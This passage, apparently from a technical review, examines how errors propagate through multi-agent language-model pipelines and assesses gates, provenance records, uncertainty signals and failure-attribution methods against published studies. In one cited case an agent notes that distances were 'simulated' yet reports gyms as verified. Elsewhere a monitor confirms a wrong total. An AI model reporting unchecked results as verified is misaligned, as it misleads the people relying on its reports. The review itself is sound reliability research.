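| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |

When the evidence was good, a model's own earlier mistake did little harm for three of the four models, but Nemotron often repeated its mistake. The insisting user also asked for confirmation, so the last column doesn't measure the effect of the mistake alone. On questions that gpt-oss had answered correctly without an earlier answer, it declined to answer the insisting user more often than it agreed.

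### Mistakes that later stages do not correct

A moderate rate of recovery from errors can make a long run much more reliable. Wang and colleagues show this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If nothing removes errors, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of removing an error, about 60% have not failed. They chose these rates for illustration, not from data.

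In their study of 95 failed runs, mostly by two multi-agent systems, a language model read each run and located the earliest fault that led to the failure. That fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In one run, an agent noted that distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

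In the remaining 28%, nothing in the trace contradicted the error, so later stages had no evidence of it. A faulty handoff can have this effect. In 10 of 59 runs by one system, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task. The agents that did the work never received the real question, so they could have answered their version correctly and still failed.

These figures don't show how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. Wang and colleagues report that no response to a detected problem fully removed the error, which is almost bound to be true when every run failed and they traced each failure to a fault that lasted until the end. No one has checked the language model's labels for agreement either, although the faults it located were mostly at or before the steps that human annotators marked as decisive.

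Errors can also become harder to detect as later stages build on them. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a reviewer without the source documents can check only whether a report is consistent, so it approves one with an inflated cost figure.

### What happens when two faults occur together

The study by Pagadala and colleagues comes closest to measuring how the faults interact, because it varies both the evidence and the earlier mistake. In one condition, the models received only distractor documents. Gemma 4 declined to answer 383 questions when it was given no earlier answer. When the researchers added its own earlier, confident wrong answer, it still declined 190 of them but repeated the wrong answer on 160.

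Distractors alone had led Gemma 4 to abstain on these questions, which is the right response to useless documents. The earlier mistake alone lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points when the passages contained the answer. Together, they often led the model to give a definite wrong answer.

Some of the change is probably due to chance, because the researchers ran each condition only once and selected questions on which the model had abstained. But Gemma 4's overall abstention rate with these documents also fell by 31.9 points when they added the earlier answer, and that comparison doesn't depend on this selection.

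The study doesn't vary compression, and none of the other studies described here varies all three faults in the same pipeline. A developer therefore has no good basis for estimating the most important number in the worked example, the 0.6 chance of using the right document after the summary has lost the qualifier. Measuring it requires an experiment that introduces the faults separately and in combination.

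## Checks at the handoffs between stages

Developers can't yet predict how the three faults will combine, but they can check each stage's output before the next stage uses it. A check right after the summary is written can still compare it with the full text, which a check on the final answer often can't do.

### What a gate can compare

The simplest gates are ordinary code. To compare a number x in a stage's output with the matching number r in the source, a gate can test whether

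|x − r| / |r| ≤ 0.02

This 2% tolerance accepts "$71 billion" for "$71.2 billion", but it also accepts a real 1% error. The gate also has to compare x with the right number in the source, which is easy to identify in a labelled field but harder to identify in a sentence.

The table applies such comparisons to the coolant pump.

| What the gate compares | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
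|---|---|---|
| A value with its source | A 42-month warranty, when the terms give 24 months | A 24-month warranty without the six-month exception |
| An identifier with the one in the previous stage | CP-07 becomes CP-70 | CP-07, when the clerk meant CP-12 |
| A unit with the unit in the source | 24 weeks instead of 24 months | 24 months, counted from delivery instead of purchase |
| A date with the permitted range | A repair booked for a day in the past | 9 October, when the clerk meant 16 October |
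| The fields with a list of required ones | No entry for the installer | The wrong installer |

The missing exception is the hardest of these to catch, because the summary contains no value that corresponds to the six months. The gate would have to start from the source and check whether each condition appears in the summary, with a rule for which omissions matter. A developer could require a field for exceptions, but code can check only whether the field is filled in, not whether it lists every exception.

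A gate also needs a better reference than the stage it checks has. The monitor for partial tool results, for example, added up the same incomplete rows as the agent and confirmed the wrong total. Language models can make comparisons that require more judgment, as the alignment and closure judges do for a trace, but they add errors of their own.

### How a wrong figure becomes an approved conclusion

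*The Hallucination Snowball*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tests gates in a four-agent pipeline that writes reports on companies. The Researcher extracts figures from financial filings, the Analyst computes changes and ratios from them, and the Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose. The Reviewer checks the prose for consistency without access to the filings.

In the paper's example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the previous year, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the text. If the previous year's figure was right, the cost fell by about 4%. Comparing each stage's input with its output would reveal a mistake only in the Researcher's stage.

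To measure how well such errors can be found later, the researchers planted 346 of them in the Researcher's output for 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers then examined the text after each stage. One was GPT-4o, which had no source and so had to judge whether the figures were plausible. The other was a program that compared the numbers with reference data, which included the Researcher's output from before the change.

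| Text checked | GPT-4o found (%) | Number matching found (%) | At least one found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer's prose | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The paper attributes the decline to the way each stage transforms the error, which makes it harder to recognise. But some of the errors probably disappeared. In a later experiment without any checks, only 65.9% of the planted numbers were still in the Writer's text and 60.7% in the final report. A writer limited to 500 words leaves out some figures, and a checker can't find the ones left out. A wrong number can still leave traces, such as the 8.3% rise, which the count of surviving numbers seems to miss. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the decline comes from errors becoming harder to recognise.

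Stronger judges found more of the errors in the Researcher's figures. Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%, compared with 51.4% for Llama 3 70B. All the judges found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, probably because a large company's costs can be off by 15% and still look plausible. Only a comparison with the source can expose such an error. The paper doesn't report the judges' false-alarm rates, so some may also have flagged many correct figures.

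### Whether early checking made the difference

The researchers then ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions: without checks, with number matching on the finished report, and with number matching at every handoff.

| Measure | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report (%) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 |
| Reports free of planted errors (%) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
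| Errors corrected (%) | 26.6 | 26.3 | 54.0 |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't support this, because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them. It couldn't have reduced the number of errors, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably chance. The gates, however, identified figures for the next agent to replace. A fair comparison would have let the final check replace figures too, or send the report back. That check could have acted on many errors, since number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text of the first experiment.

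The paper also models the errors as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. If sₖ is the probability that an error escapes the gate at handoff k, then for n agents

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

The gates after the Researcher, the Analyst and the Writer detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors, so the model predicts

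0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted. They also infer from the 10.7% that nearly 90% of errors cannot be recovered once they are in the prose.

This inference depends on the percentages, which seem to be shares of all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier gates had already removed. In the gated run, 96.8% of the planted numbers were in the Researcher's text, 70.2% in the Analyst's and 24.6% in the Writer's, so the last gate had at most about a quarter of the errors to find. If every planted number a gate detected was still in the text, the three gates found about 78%, 74% and 43% of the planted numbers present. The last gate did worse than the others, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

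The formula also treats escapes from different gates as independent. The gate after the Researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three gates together caught 76.9%. The remaining 23.1% escaped every gate, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. The final report contained fewer errors than that, probably because some of the wrong numbers dropped out on their own. The rough agreement between 10.6% and 16.2% is therefore a coincidence.

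The overlap isn't surprising, because all three gates made the same kind of comparison. If a gate can't match "71200" with "$71.2 billion", another copy of it probably can't either. A later gate would add more if it checked something else, such as whether the Analyst's percentages follow from the Researcher's amounts. Raw figures are still worth checking early, when they are easiest to match with a source.

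Only 1 of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value, but in 87 cases a later agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the report. The researchers attribute the lower consistency score to these gaps. The model that gave the score had no access to the true figures, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

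These gates seem to have had reference data prepared for the test, whereas a working pipeline would have to find the right figures in the filings itself. The planted errors were also large and numerical, and most of the models are now old. The study did not test errors of less than 5%, which would be harder to catch.

Errors don't always grow when there are no checks between stages. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) followed claims through 500 chains of agents. In chains of three, a hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual consistency fell slightly too, so the later agents removed some false claims but also damaged some true ones.

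### Gates that enforce a contract

A gate can also compare an output with rules written in advance. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial system that checks each handoff against a contract, which is a machine-readable record of limits, approved parties and values that must not change. The check does not use a language model.

In a demonstration, one agent prices an order with a 40% discount although the contract allows only 10%. The arithmetic is correct and every field is filled in, so the next agent would send the invoice if the gate didn't stop it. In other tests, the gates stopped an insurance payment of €1,310 when the correct amount was €810, and caught a product listed at different prices on three marketplaces.

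Elina planted wrong data in six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 522 trials, a third ran without gates, a third with gates that only logged problems, and a third with gates that could stop the run. A program scored each run on seven checks.

The first version of the paper reported better scores in all six workflows. Elina later found that for three of them, the scoring program had given full marks to any run that a gate stopped early, even if the work was correct. The second version withdraws the claim and gives the results below. "Justified stops only" compares runs in which the gated version finished or stopped because of a verified defect. The last column counts every other stop as a failure to deliver.

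| Workflow | Runs stopped | False alarms | Change in score, justified stops only (%) | Change in score, other stops count as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1 | −15.9 |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1 | −60.8 |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8 | −23.1 |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7 | +7.7 |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6 | +8.3 |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1 | −21.1 |

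A working system's results would probably fall between those in the last two columns. Leaving out the false alarms makes the gates look better than they are, and for hospital triage it leaves only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. Counting each false alarm as a total failure is too harsh if a person can review the stop and let the run continue.

Elina read all 94 stops by hand. The gates had caught 45 planted defects and 13 that nobody had planted, and one stop was a justified request for human help. The other 35 were false alarms, so the gates wrongly stopped a fifth of the 174 runs they controlled. Most of the false alarms occurred because the gate looked for sources in only one place and ignored those the agents had recorded elsewhere. Every handoff had to name its sources because failures in earlier trials had left the system in its strictest mode. Eight more false alarms came from answers that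 were correctly empty, such as the allergy list of a patient with no allergies.

In four insurance cases, an agent correctly refused a claim and set the payment at €0, but the gate stopped the run because its rule contained the amount due for a valid claim. The gate is code without a language model, so it gives the same verdict on the same input every time and would have rejected every such refusal. Running the check again can't reveal the mistake, but a person who reviews one of the stopped runs can correct the rule for all future cases.

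A wrong rule can also fail without raising an alarm, for example by reading a field that never contains the value it checks for. Elina therefore warns against treating a lack of alarms as proof that the output is right. The defect may never have occurred in the test, an agent may have corrected it, or the run may have stopped before the rule applied.

Elina has since repaired the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet reported new live runs. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the results because the main program and the method for building the rules are proprietary.

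Contracts work best when someone can state the right value or limit in advance. A developer who knew about the six-month exception could write a rule that requires the installer's name before any warranty booking. But someone would have to read the terms carefully first, and the developer would need a similar rule for every supplier.

### Consistency checks and structured handoffs

Broader checks don't need a separate contract, because they compare a model's output with its own instructions and input. In *AgentFixer* (2026), Mulian, Galanti and colleagues at IBM describe 15 tools of this kind. One is a program that checks whether the model cut short or changed details from the input, or invented new ones. Another uses a language model to find actions that don't match the reasoning given for them.

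The researchers applied the tools to 1,940 model calls that IBM's agent system made on 24 AppWorld tasks. They report detection rates of 64 to 88%, but note that many of the detected problems caused no failure. With about 27 calls per run, a gate that stopped at every alarm would let hardly any run finish. The paper doesn't report how many of the alarms were correct or how many errors the tools missed.

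The IBM team used the alarms to improve the system's prompts instead. The average success rate for each of three models then rose by 3 to 4 percentage points on 204 tasks from WebArena, a test in which agents operate websites. This is evidence that the tools help with diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they would work as gates. The tools also don't verify a call's input, so they can't detect what an earlier summary dropped.

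Changing the form of the handoff can prevent some errors without stopping the pipeline. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* compares two kinds of three-agent pipeline on multiple-choice questions. In the simple kind, each agent receives the question and the current answer and returns a letter. In the structured kind, a Planner, an Executor and a Critic pass on their answers in a fixed format.

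The study tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three benchmarks. The structured version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, equal in two and less accurate in five. The differences ranged from a gain of 36.2 percentage points to a loss of 2.3. On average, accuracy rose by 17.3 points on programming questions, 4.4 on exam questions and 1.6 on logic questions.

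The programming results suggest that the large gains came from stopping the final model from replacing right answers with wrong ones. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of these questions correctly and GPT-4o alone 69.3%. When GPT-4o ran the final stage after two Gemini stages, the simple pipeline scored only 71.7%, so GPT-4o must often have changed a right answer to a wrong one. With structured handoffs, the same combination scored 98.4%. The study doesn't separate the effects of the roles, the format and the prompts, so it is unclear which of them made GPT-4o keep the right answers.

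The best structured pipelines beat the best single model by only about one point on two of the three benchmarks and tied it on the third. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models, and the slower ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question. Structured handoffs are therefore easiest to justify when a task needs several stages anyway.

### Passing the source along with the claim

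A stage can check a claim more easily if the claim comes with a record of its origin, called provenance. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the effect of attaching to each claim its source, the evidence for it, the earlier stages it passed through and a label for whether it has support.

They took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and passed each one through five small open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to write a short "verified summary" for the next without receiving any new evidence. In the ordinary version, the models passed on only the text. The table shows the state of the claims after the last stage.

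| Pipeline | What moved on | Same meaning as the original (%) | Unsupported share of the content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, five times | Text only | 62.7 | 31.1 |
| One model, five times | Text and provenance | 97.0 | 2.1 |
| Five different models | Text only | 31.3 | 59.0 |
| Five different models | Text and provenance | 95.7 | 2.9 |

The effect is large, but provenance may not be the cause. The models with provenance returned a structured record with a field for the claim, which probably encouraged them to copy it. In the pipeline of five different models, the first three stages left every claim's meaning unchanged, and the measured distance from the original wording rounded to zero. The study didn't test the same record without the source information. Copying also works only if a stage has nothing else to do, because an analyst that calculates a ratio or a summariser that combines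 four pages has to write something new.

Cao and Dou measured whether a claim stayed the same, not whether it was true. A false claim can therefore reach the end intact, labeled as unsupported. The label is useful if the last stage or a human reader acts on it, but the experiment didn't test whether they do. Some models also damaged the record. In the mixed pipeline, Mistral returned it complete in only 64.6% of cases.

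In the pump example, provenance would attach the location of the supplier's terms to the 24-month warranty claim. The label "supported" would be accurate but wouldn't show that an exception was missing. The source judge for compaction has the same limit. However, if a later stage received information about the outside contractor, it could use the location to open the full terms, which it couldn't do with the warranty sentence alone.

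The record is hardest to maintain where information is compressed. Reliably following individual claims through paraphrases, summaries and stored memories in long runs is an open problem, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence.

### Passing the doubt along with the decision

Neither a source nor the single pump number in the booking form shows the next stage how close the decision was. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it "confidence laundering" when an uncertain choice becomes a clean output that later stages trust too much. They report that in every model they tested, later stages were less overconfident when the output came with a signal of uncertainty.

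*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes between a signal that is a single number and one that describes what remains open. A number is easy to pass on, but the next stage can't determine from "60% sure" whether the pump, the date or the payer is in doubt, so it can't choose what to ask the clerk. A list of open questions provides that information but makes the context longer.

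In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose passing on the candidate answers themselves, each with a weight and some of the model's internal numbers. Let bᵢ be the weight that candidate i had before the handoff, pᵢ the weight it gets from new evidence, and α the influence of that evidence, from 0 to 1. Apart from a learned correction for each candidate, one version of the method computes the new weight as

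wᵢ = (1 − α) × bᵢ + α × pᵢ

Suppose CP-07 starts with a weight of 0.6 and CP-12 with 0.4, the weights based on the maintenance log are 0.2 and 0.8, and α is 0.5. The new weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the booking changes to CP-12. A stage that received only "CP-07" would have had no second candidate to compare with the log.

The researchers tested the method with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. One part of the system formed an answer from private evidence, and another received the handoff and then new public evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the method scored 83.1 out of 100 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 78.7 for the best of four other methods that track uncertainty. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 80.1 and 71.9.

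The method was also better at detecting its own errors. With Qwen3-8B, it gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 70% for the best alternative. But it needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internal numbers, and developers don't have that access for most commercial models.

Passing uncertainty to the next stage also helps only if the earlier stage was uncertain. A summariser that reports a 24-month warranty would probably attach high confidence to it, because that figure is in the terms.

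## Tracing a failure to its source and testing for it in advance

Some wrong answers will get past every check, and someone then has to find out which step to fix. Developers can also look for weak points before release by changing one input at a time and comparing the outcomes. Both tasks require knowing whether changing one thing would change the outcome.

### What counts as the decisive step

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. Let τ be the failed run. Let R(τ, t) be the run that follows when someone replaces the action at step t with the ideal one and lets the system continue from there. The steps whose correction would have helped form the set

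K = {t : R(τ, t) succeeds}

and the decisive step is the smallest t in K.

This definition is easy to apply when one step contains an obvious mistake, such as a figure copied wrongly from a filing. It is harder to apply in the coolant pump case, where every step is sound given its input. The search phrase could have included exceptions, the summary could have kept the six-month rule, and the agent could have reopened the terms when the inventory record mentioned an outside contractor. Any of these changes might have prevented the wrong booking. The search phrase comes first, so it is decisive if an ideal phrase would have covered an exception that nobody had mentioned. If that is too much to expect, the summary is decisive. The definition doesn't settle which step is decisive, because it assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action.

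The set K can also be empty, which is most likely when several faults occur together. For example, if the agent books the wrong pump on the wrong date, correcting either choice alone still leaves a wrong booking, so the run has no decisive step.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead define the source of a failure as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake and misses it, that component is blamed. Suppose the pump pipeline had a reviewer with access to the full warranty terms. The source would then be the reviewer, although under Xia and colleagues' definition it would still be the summary or the search phrase. A developer might want to fix both the reviewer and the earlier step.

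Chance complicates either definition, because a language model may act differently each time it continues from the same point. A single successful replay could be luck. It is safer to replay many times and estimate the effect of step t as

Pr(success with step t corrected) − Pr(success with step t unchanged)

If 17 of 20 replays succeed with the exception restored to the summary and 2 of 20 succeed with the original summary, restoring the exception raises the success rate by an estimated 75 percentage points.

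### How well models find it

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under a coordinating agent, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. Their collection records both what each component received and what it produced, unlike the earlier Who&When collection. Three people labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run.

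A model then tried to find the same component and step. In the main test, GPT-4o worked as an agent that could look up any part of the trace. It also received the right answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

| What the model could read | Right component (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and system description | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
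| Full trace | 66 | 30 |

The often-quoted 76% improvement is the relative change from 17% to 30% of steps. Inputs matter especially for the failures discussed here, because a log of outputs records that one stage wrote a summary and a later one reached a conclusion, but not whether the later stage could still read the original document. Without knowing what the later stage could read, nobody can tell a reasoning error from a reasonable conclusion drawn from poor material.

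Even with the full trace, GPT-4o missed the step in 70% of cases. Some of these misses may be debatable, since the annotators' initial agreement on steps was only moderate to substantial (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). GPT-4o is also old, and current models may do better. But accuracy on steps fell to 26% without the right answer, which developers often don't have when they investigate a failure.

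In Magentic-One, the model found 8% of the decisive steps that came early, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those that came late. These percentages are rough because only 91 runs were divided among the three groups, but the difference is large. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a badly divided task, may become visible only when a later step fails. This isn't a general rule, since accuracy was fairly stable across positions in the other two systems. It is still a concern for pipelines, because search phrases and summaries usually come early.

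The researchers also tried replaying runs. The model proposed up to three candidate steps, changed the input at each one to prevent the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. The method doesn't test whether the whole run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose a short window because many failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not make a long run succeed, and because longer replays vary more by chance. A short window suits mistakes with immediate effects, but it would be less useful for the pump, where the agent might need the six-month rule only several steps later.

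### Why late steps get the blame

Xia and colleagues propose AgentLocate, in which one model, the judge, identifies the agent and step responsible for a failure. Three other copies of the model, each with a different prompt, review that verdict and vote on it, with votes weighted by their stated confidence. The researchers then train the judge on these reviews and use it alone for new failures.

They tested it on Who&When, which has short runs of about 9 steps and long ones of about 50. The table gives results with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, without access to the correct answers. AgenTracer is an earlier method that learns from replayed runs.

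| Method | Agent, short runs (%) | Step, short runs (%) | Agent, long runs (%) | Step, long runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 31.0 | 19.0 | 45.8 | 4.2 |
| AgenTracer | 45.2 | 11.9 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentLocate | 69.0 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 16.7 |

The percentages come from only 42 short and 24 long runs, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. With five reviewers instead of three, accuracy at identifying the responsible agent in short runs fell from 69.0% to 52.4%, and with seven it rose to 66.7%. These swings suggest that chance plays a large part. AgentLocate also found none of the decisive steps in the 12 longest traces. Those traces had about 5,200 tokens or more, and many real agent runs are far longer.

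The methods often attributed failures to agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run. Xia and colleagues explain that upstream mistakes first become visible there, so the judge mistakes the place where an error appears for its source. Those agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so the judge may partly have been guessing agents that are often at fault.

One of their examples shows how hard the labels are to settle. A user asks how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, according to Wikipedia. A recycling expert repeatedly fails to find the price per bottle, and a validation expert then uses an assumed price. The label marks the assumption as the decisive step. But if the price was on Wikipedia, a successful search at an earlier step would also have changed the outcome.

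### Repairing a run from the located step

Once developers know where a run went wrong, they can keep the work before that point. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, apply this to systems that alternate between searching and reasoning. A diagnosis model reads the failed run and works through a fixed order of checks:

1. If the answer is right but worded differently from the reference answer, the fault is in the format, and the system only rewrites the answer.
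2. If the retrieved documents contain what the answer requires, the fault is in the reasoning. The system keeps the steps before the first faulty one and reasons again from all the documents.
3. If the documents are insufficient although a query was sensible, the fault is in the retriever. The system rewords the failed queries and retrieves more results.
4. If the queries themselves rest on a wrong assumption, the fault is in the search. The system makes a new plan from that point and searches again.

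The researchers tested this on failed answers to multi-step questions from three search systems. The table shows the percentage of failures that each method turned into an exact match with the reference answer, averaged over three benchmarks. RAG-Critic is an earlier method that identifies a broad type of error and makes a new plan.

| Search system | Model | Run again (%) | RAG-Critic (%) | Doctor-RAG (%) |
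|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 13.9 | 21.8 |
| Search-o1 | Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 9.9 | 22.5 |
| Search-R1 | Qwen3-8B | 16.6 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| ReAct | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6 | 5.3 | 15.5 |
| Search-o1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| Search-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9 | 2.7 | 12.4 |

Doctor-RAG was better than a plain second attempt in every row, though by only about 3 points with Search-R1 and Qwen3-8B. Including diagnosis, it took between a quarter and just over half the time of a full rerun.

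Part of the method's lead comes from repairing format errors, where the answer was already right. For these, the system writes at least ten versions of the answer and succeeds if any one matches. Format errors account for roughly a quarter of all repairs, so the method corrected fewer wrong answers than a reader would infer from the table.

The diagnosis model also receives the right answer, even in the final tests. This suits a developer studying known failures, but a working system can't repair its answers this way because it can't identify which ones are wrong. Jiao and colleagues report that the diagnoses were 81.3% accurate, but they measured this against labels from the larger model used to train the diagnosis model. The figure therefore measures how well the diagnosis model reproduced the larger model's labels, not how often either model was right.

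Suppose the diagnosis model was given the pump case and the correct answer, "not covered". If the trace contained only the summary, the model would rate the evidence as insufficient and the query as sensible, and would attribute the failure to the retriever. The system would then search again, although the first search had found the right terms. The second search might correct the answer if the new text included the exception, but the summariser that dropped the exception would be unchanged and could drop it again.

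### Scoring steps before the answer is known

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) train a model to score each step of a search instead of waiting for the final answer. The model reads the question, the earlier steps with their retrieved documents, and the current step. It writes a short explanation, then gives a 1 for a good step or a 0 for a bad one. A bad step doesn't invalidate the later ones, because the agent may recover.

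A larger model, QwQ-32B, labelled about 110,000 steps to train the scorer. The model was told to label a query as bad if it was vague, repeated a failed attempt or returned irrelevant documents. Reasoning counted as good if it drew useful information from the documents or identified a specific gap, and an answer counted as good if it followed from the documents.

The main use of the scorer is to train another model to search. For each question, the researchers explored a tree of possible steps and ranked alternatives by

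V = Q + 0.3 × r

where r is the step's own score and Q reflects the results of the paths that continue from it, mainly the quality of their final answers. They then trained the search model to prefer the higher-ranked steps. In this way, a step that reaches the right answer by luck gets less credit than a sound step with the same result.

Across five benchmarks, the trained model answered 34.5% of questions exactly right on average, compared with 32.7% when the researchers left out the step scores. The benefit depends on how much weight the step scores get. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 31.4%, which is worse than using no step scores, while a weight of 1.0 gave 33.4%.

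The scorer can also help choose among finished attempts. The researchers generated 128 attempts per question and weighted each attempt's vote by its lowest step score. On HotpotQA, this method scored 59.5 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer, compared with 54.6 for a simple majority vote. The gains on two other benchmarks were 1.6 and 2.6 points. In these experiments, the researchers didn't use the scorer to stop faulty runs.

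The reliability of the labels varied by type of step. When Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 499 steps under the same rules, it agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of answers, 77% of searches and 56% of separate reasoning steps. After correction for chance, agreement on the reasoning steps was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues argue that answers and searches matter more for training. But a system may drift from the original question during its reasoning, where these labels are least reliable.

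The labelling rules also forbid using outside knowledge. That is sensible for catching invented facts, but a scorer trained this way would probably approve the conclusion that the pump is under warranty.

### Changing one input and running the test again

Before release, developers can test for the three faults using tasks whose correct outcomes are known. They run each task with a fault present, then again with only that fault removed.

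The test for a compression error replaces the summary with the full source. Because a model may overlook a detail in a long source, a useful third version keeps the summary and adds only the missing qualifier. If this version also succeeds, the lost qualifier probably caused the failure.

For retrieval, investigators replace a distractor with a neutral passage of the same length. Deleting the distractor would also shorten the context, which alone may improve the answer.

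The test for an unclear request compares "book a repair for the coolant pump in hall 3" with "book a repair for coolant pump CP-12 in hall 3". It needs a fixed intended meaning and a simulated user who can supply that meaning if the system asks. The right final booking is then the same in both versions, and the system is not penalized for asking.

Each version needs several runs, because outcomes change even when the input doesn't. Suppose a system completes a task correctly with probability p. Two runs on identical input then have different outcomes with probability

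2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, this is 18%. A developer who ran each such task once with the full source and once with the summary would see the outcome change in 18% of tasks even if the summary did no harm. The financial experiment described earlier included repeated readings of the full document to measure this variation.

The problem is worse if developers test only on past failures. In the Doctor-RAG experiments, running failed questions again fixed 7 to 17% of them. A new summariser that fixes 12% of known failures may therefore be no better than the old one. To find out, developers need to rerun the old version on the same failures. They also need to check whether the new one causes failures on tasks that used to succeed.

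The same paper shows how much such results can vary. Jiao and colleagues took 587 failures that their model had misdiagnosed and tried again to repair them, this time using the teacher's labels. The repair rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8%. But elsewhere they give the original rate for misdiagnosed failures as 10.5%, apparently for the same 587 cases. The two baselines differ by 6.7 percentage points, more than twice the 2.6-point improvement.

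### Testing all three faults together

Tests that change one thing at a time can miss faults that do most of their harm in combination. The following design is a proposal for measuring this combined harm.

Each of the three faults is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, or arms, of every task. All arms use the same tasks and model version, and each task runs several times in every arm. The error rates below are invented.

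| Arm | Source text | Distractor | Request | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | No | Clear | 4 |
| 2 | Summary | No | Clear | 10 |
| 3 | Full | Yes | Clear | 9 |
| 4 | Summary | Yes | Clear | 27 |
| 5 | Full | No | Unclear | 12 |
| 6 | Summary | No | Unclear | 20 |
| 7 | Full | Yes | Unclear | 19 |
| 8 | Summary | Yes | Unclear | 45 |

A test of the summary alone would show 6 additional errors per 100 runs (comparing arms 1 and 2). When a distractor and an unclear request are also present, the same summary adds 26 (comparing arms 7 and 8).

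To measure how two faults interact, let e be the error rate, with a first digit of 1 if the system receives the summary and a second digit of 1 if there is a distractor. The interaction is

(e11 − e10) − (e01 − e00)

This is the harm a distractor does when the system has the summary, minus the harm it does when the system has the full source. For clear requests,

(27 − 10) − (9 − 4) = 17 − 5 = 12 points

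If the two harms added up, the error rate in arm 4 would be 4 + 6 + 5 = 15%. The other 12 points come from the combination. For unclear requests, the interaction is (45 − 20) − (19 − 12) = 18 points. The three-way interaction is therefore 18 − 12 = 6 points, so combining the summary and distractor adds 6 more points of error when the request is unclear.

An interaction of zero doesn't mean that two faults are independent. Suppose each fault alone causes an error in half of all runs, and there are no other errors. If the faults act independently, both together cause an error in 75% of runs, not the 100% that would make the interaction zero, so the formula gives −25 points. A negative result may therefore just mean that a run counts as one error even when either fault alone would have made it fail.

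Interactions also take many runs to measure. With n independent runs per arm, the 95% margin of error for a two-factor interaction is about

1.96 × √(sum of e(1 − e) over the four arms / n)

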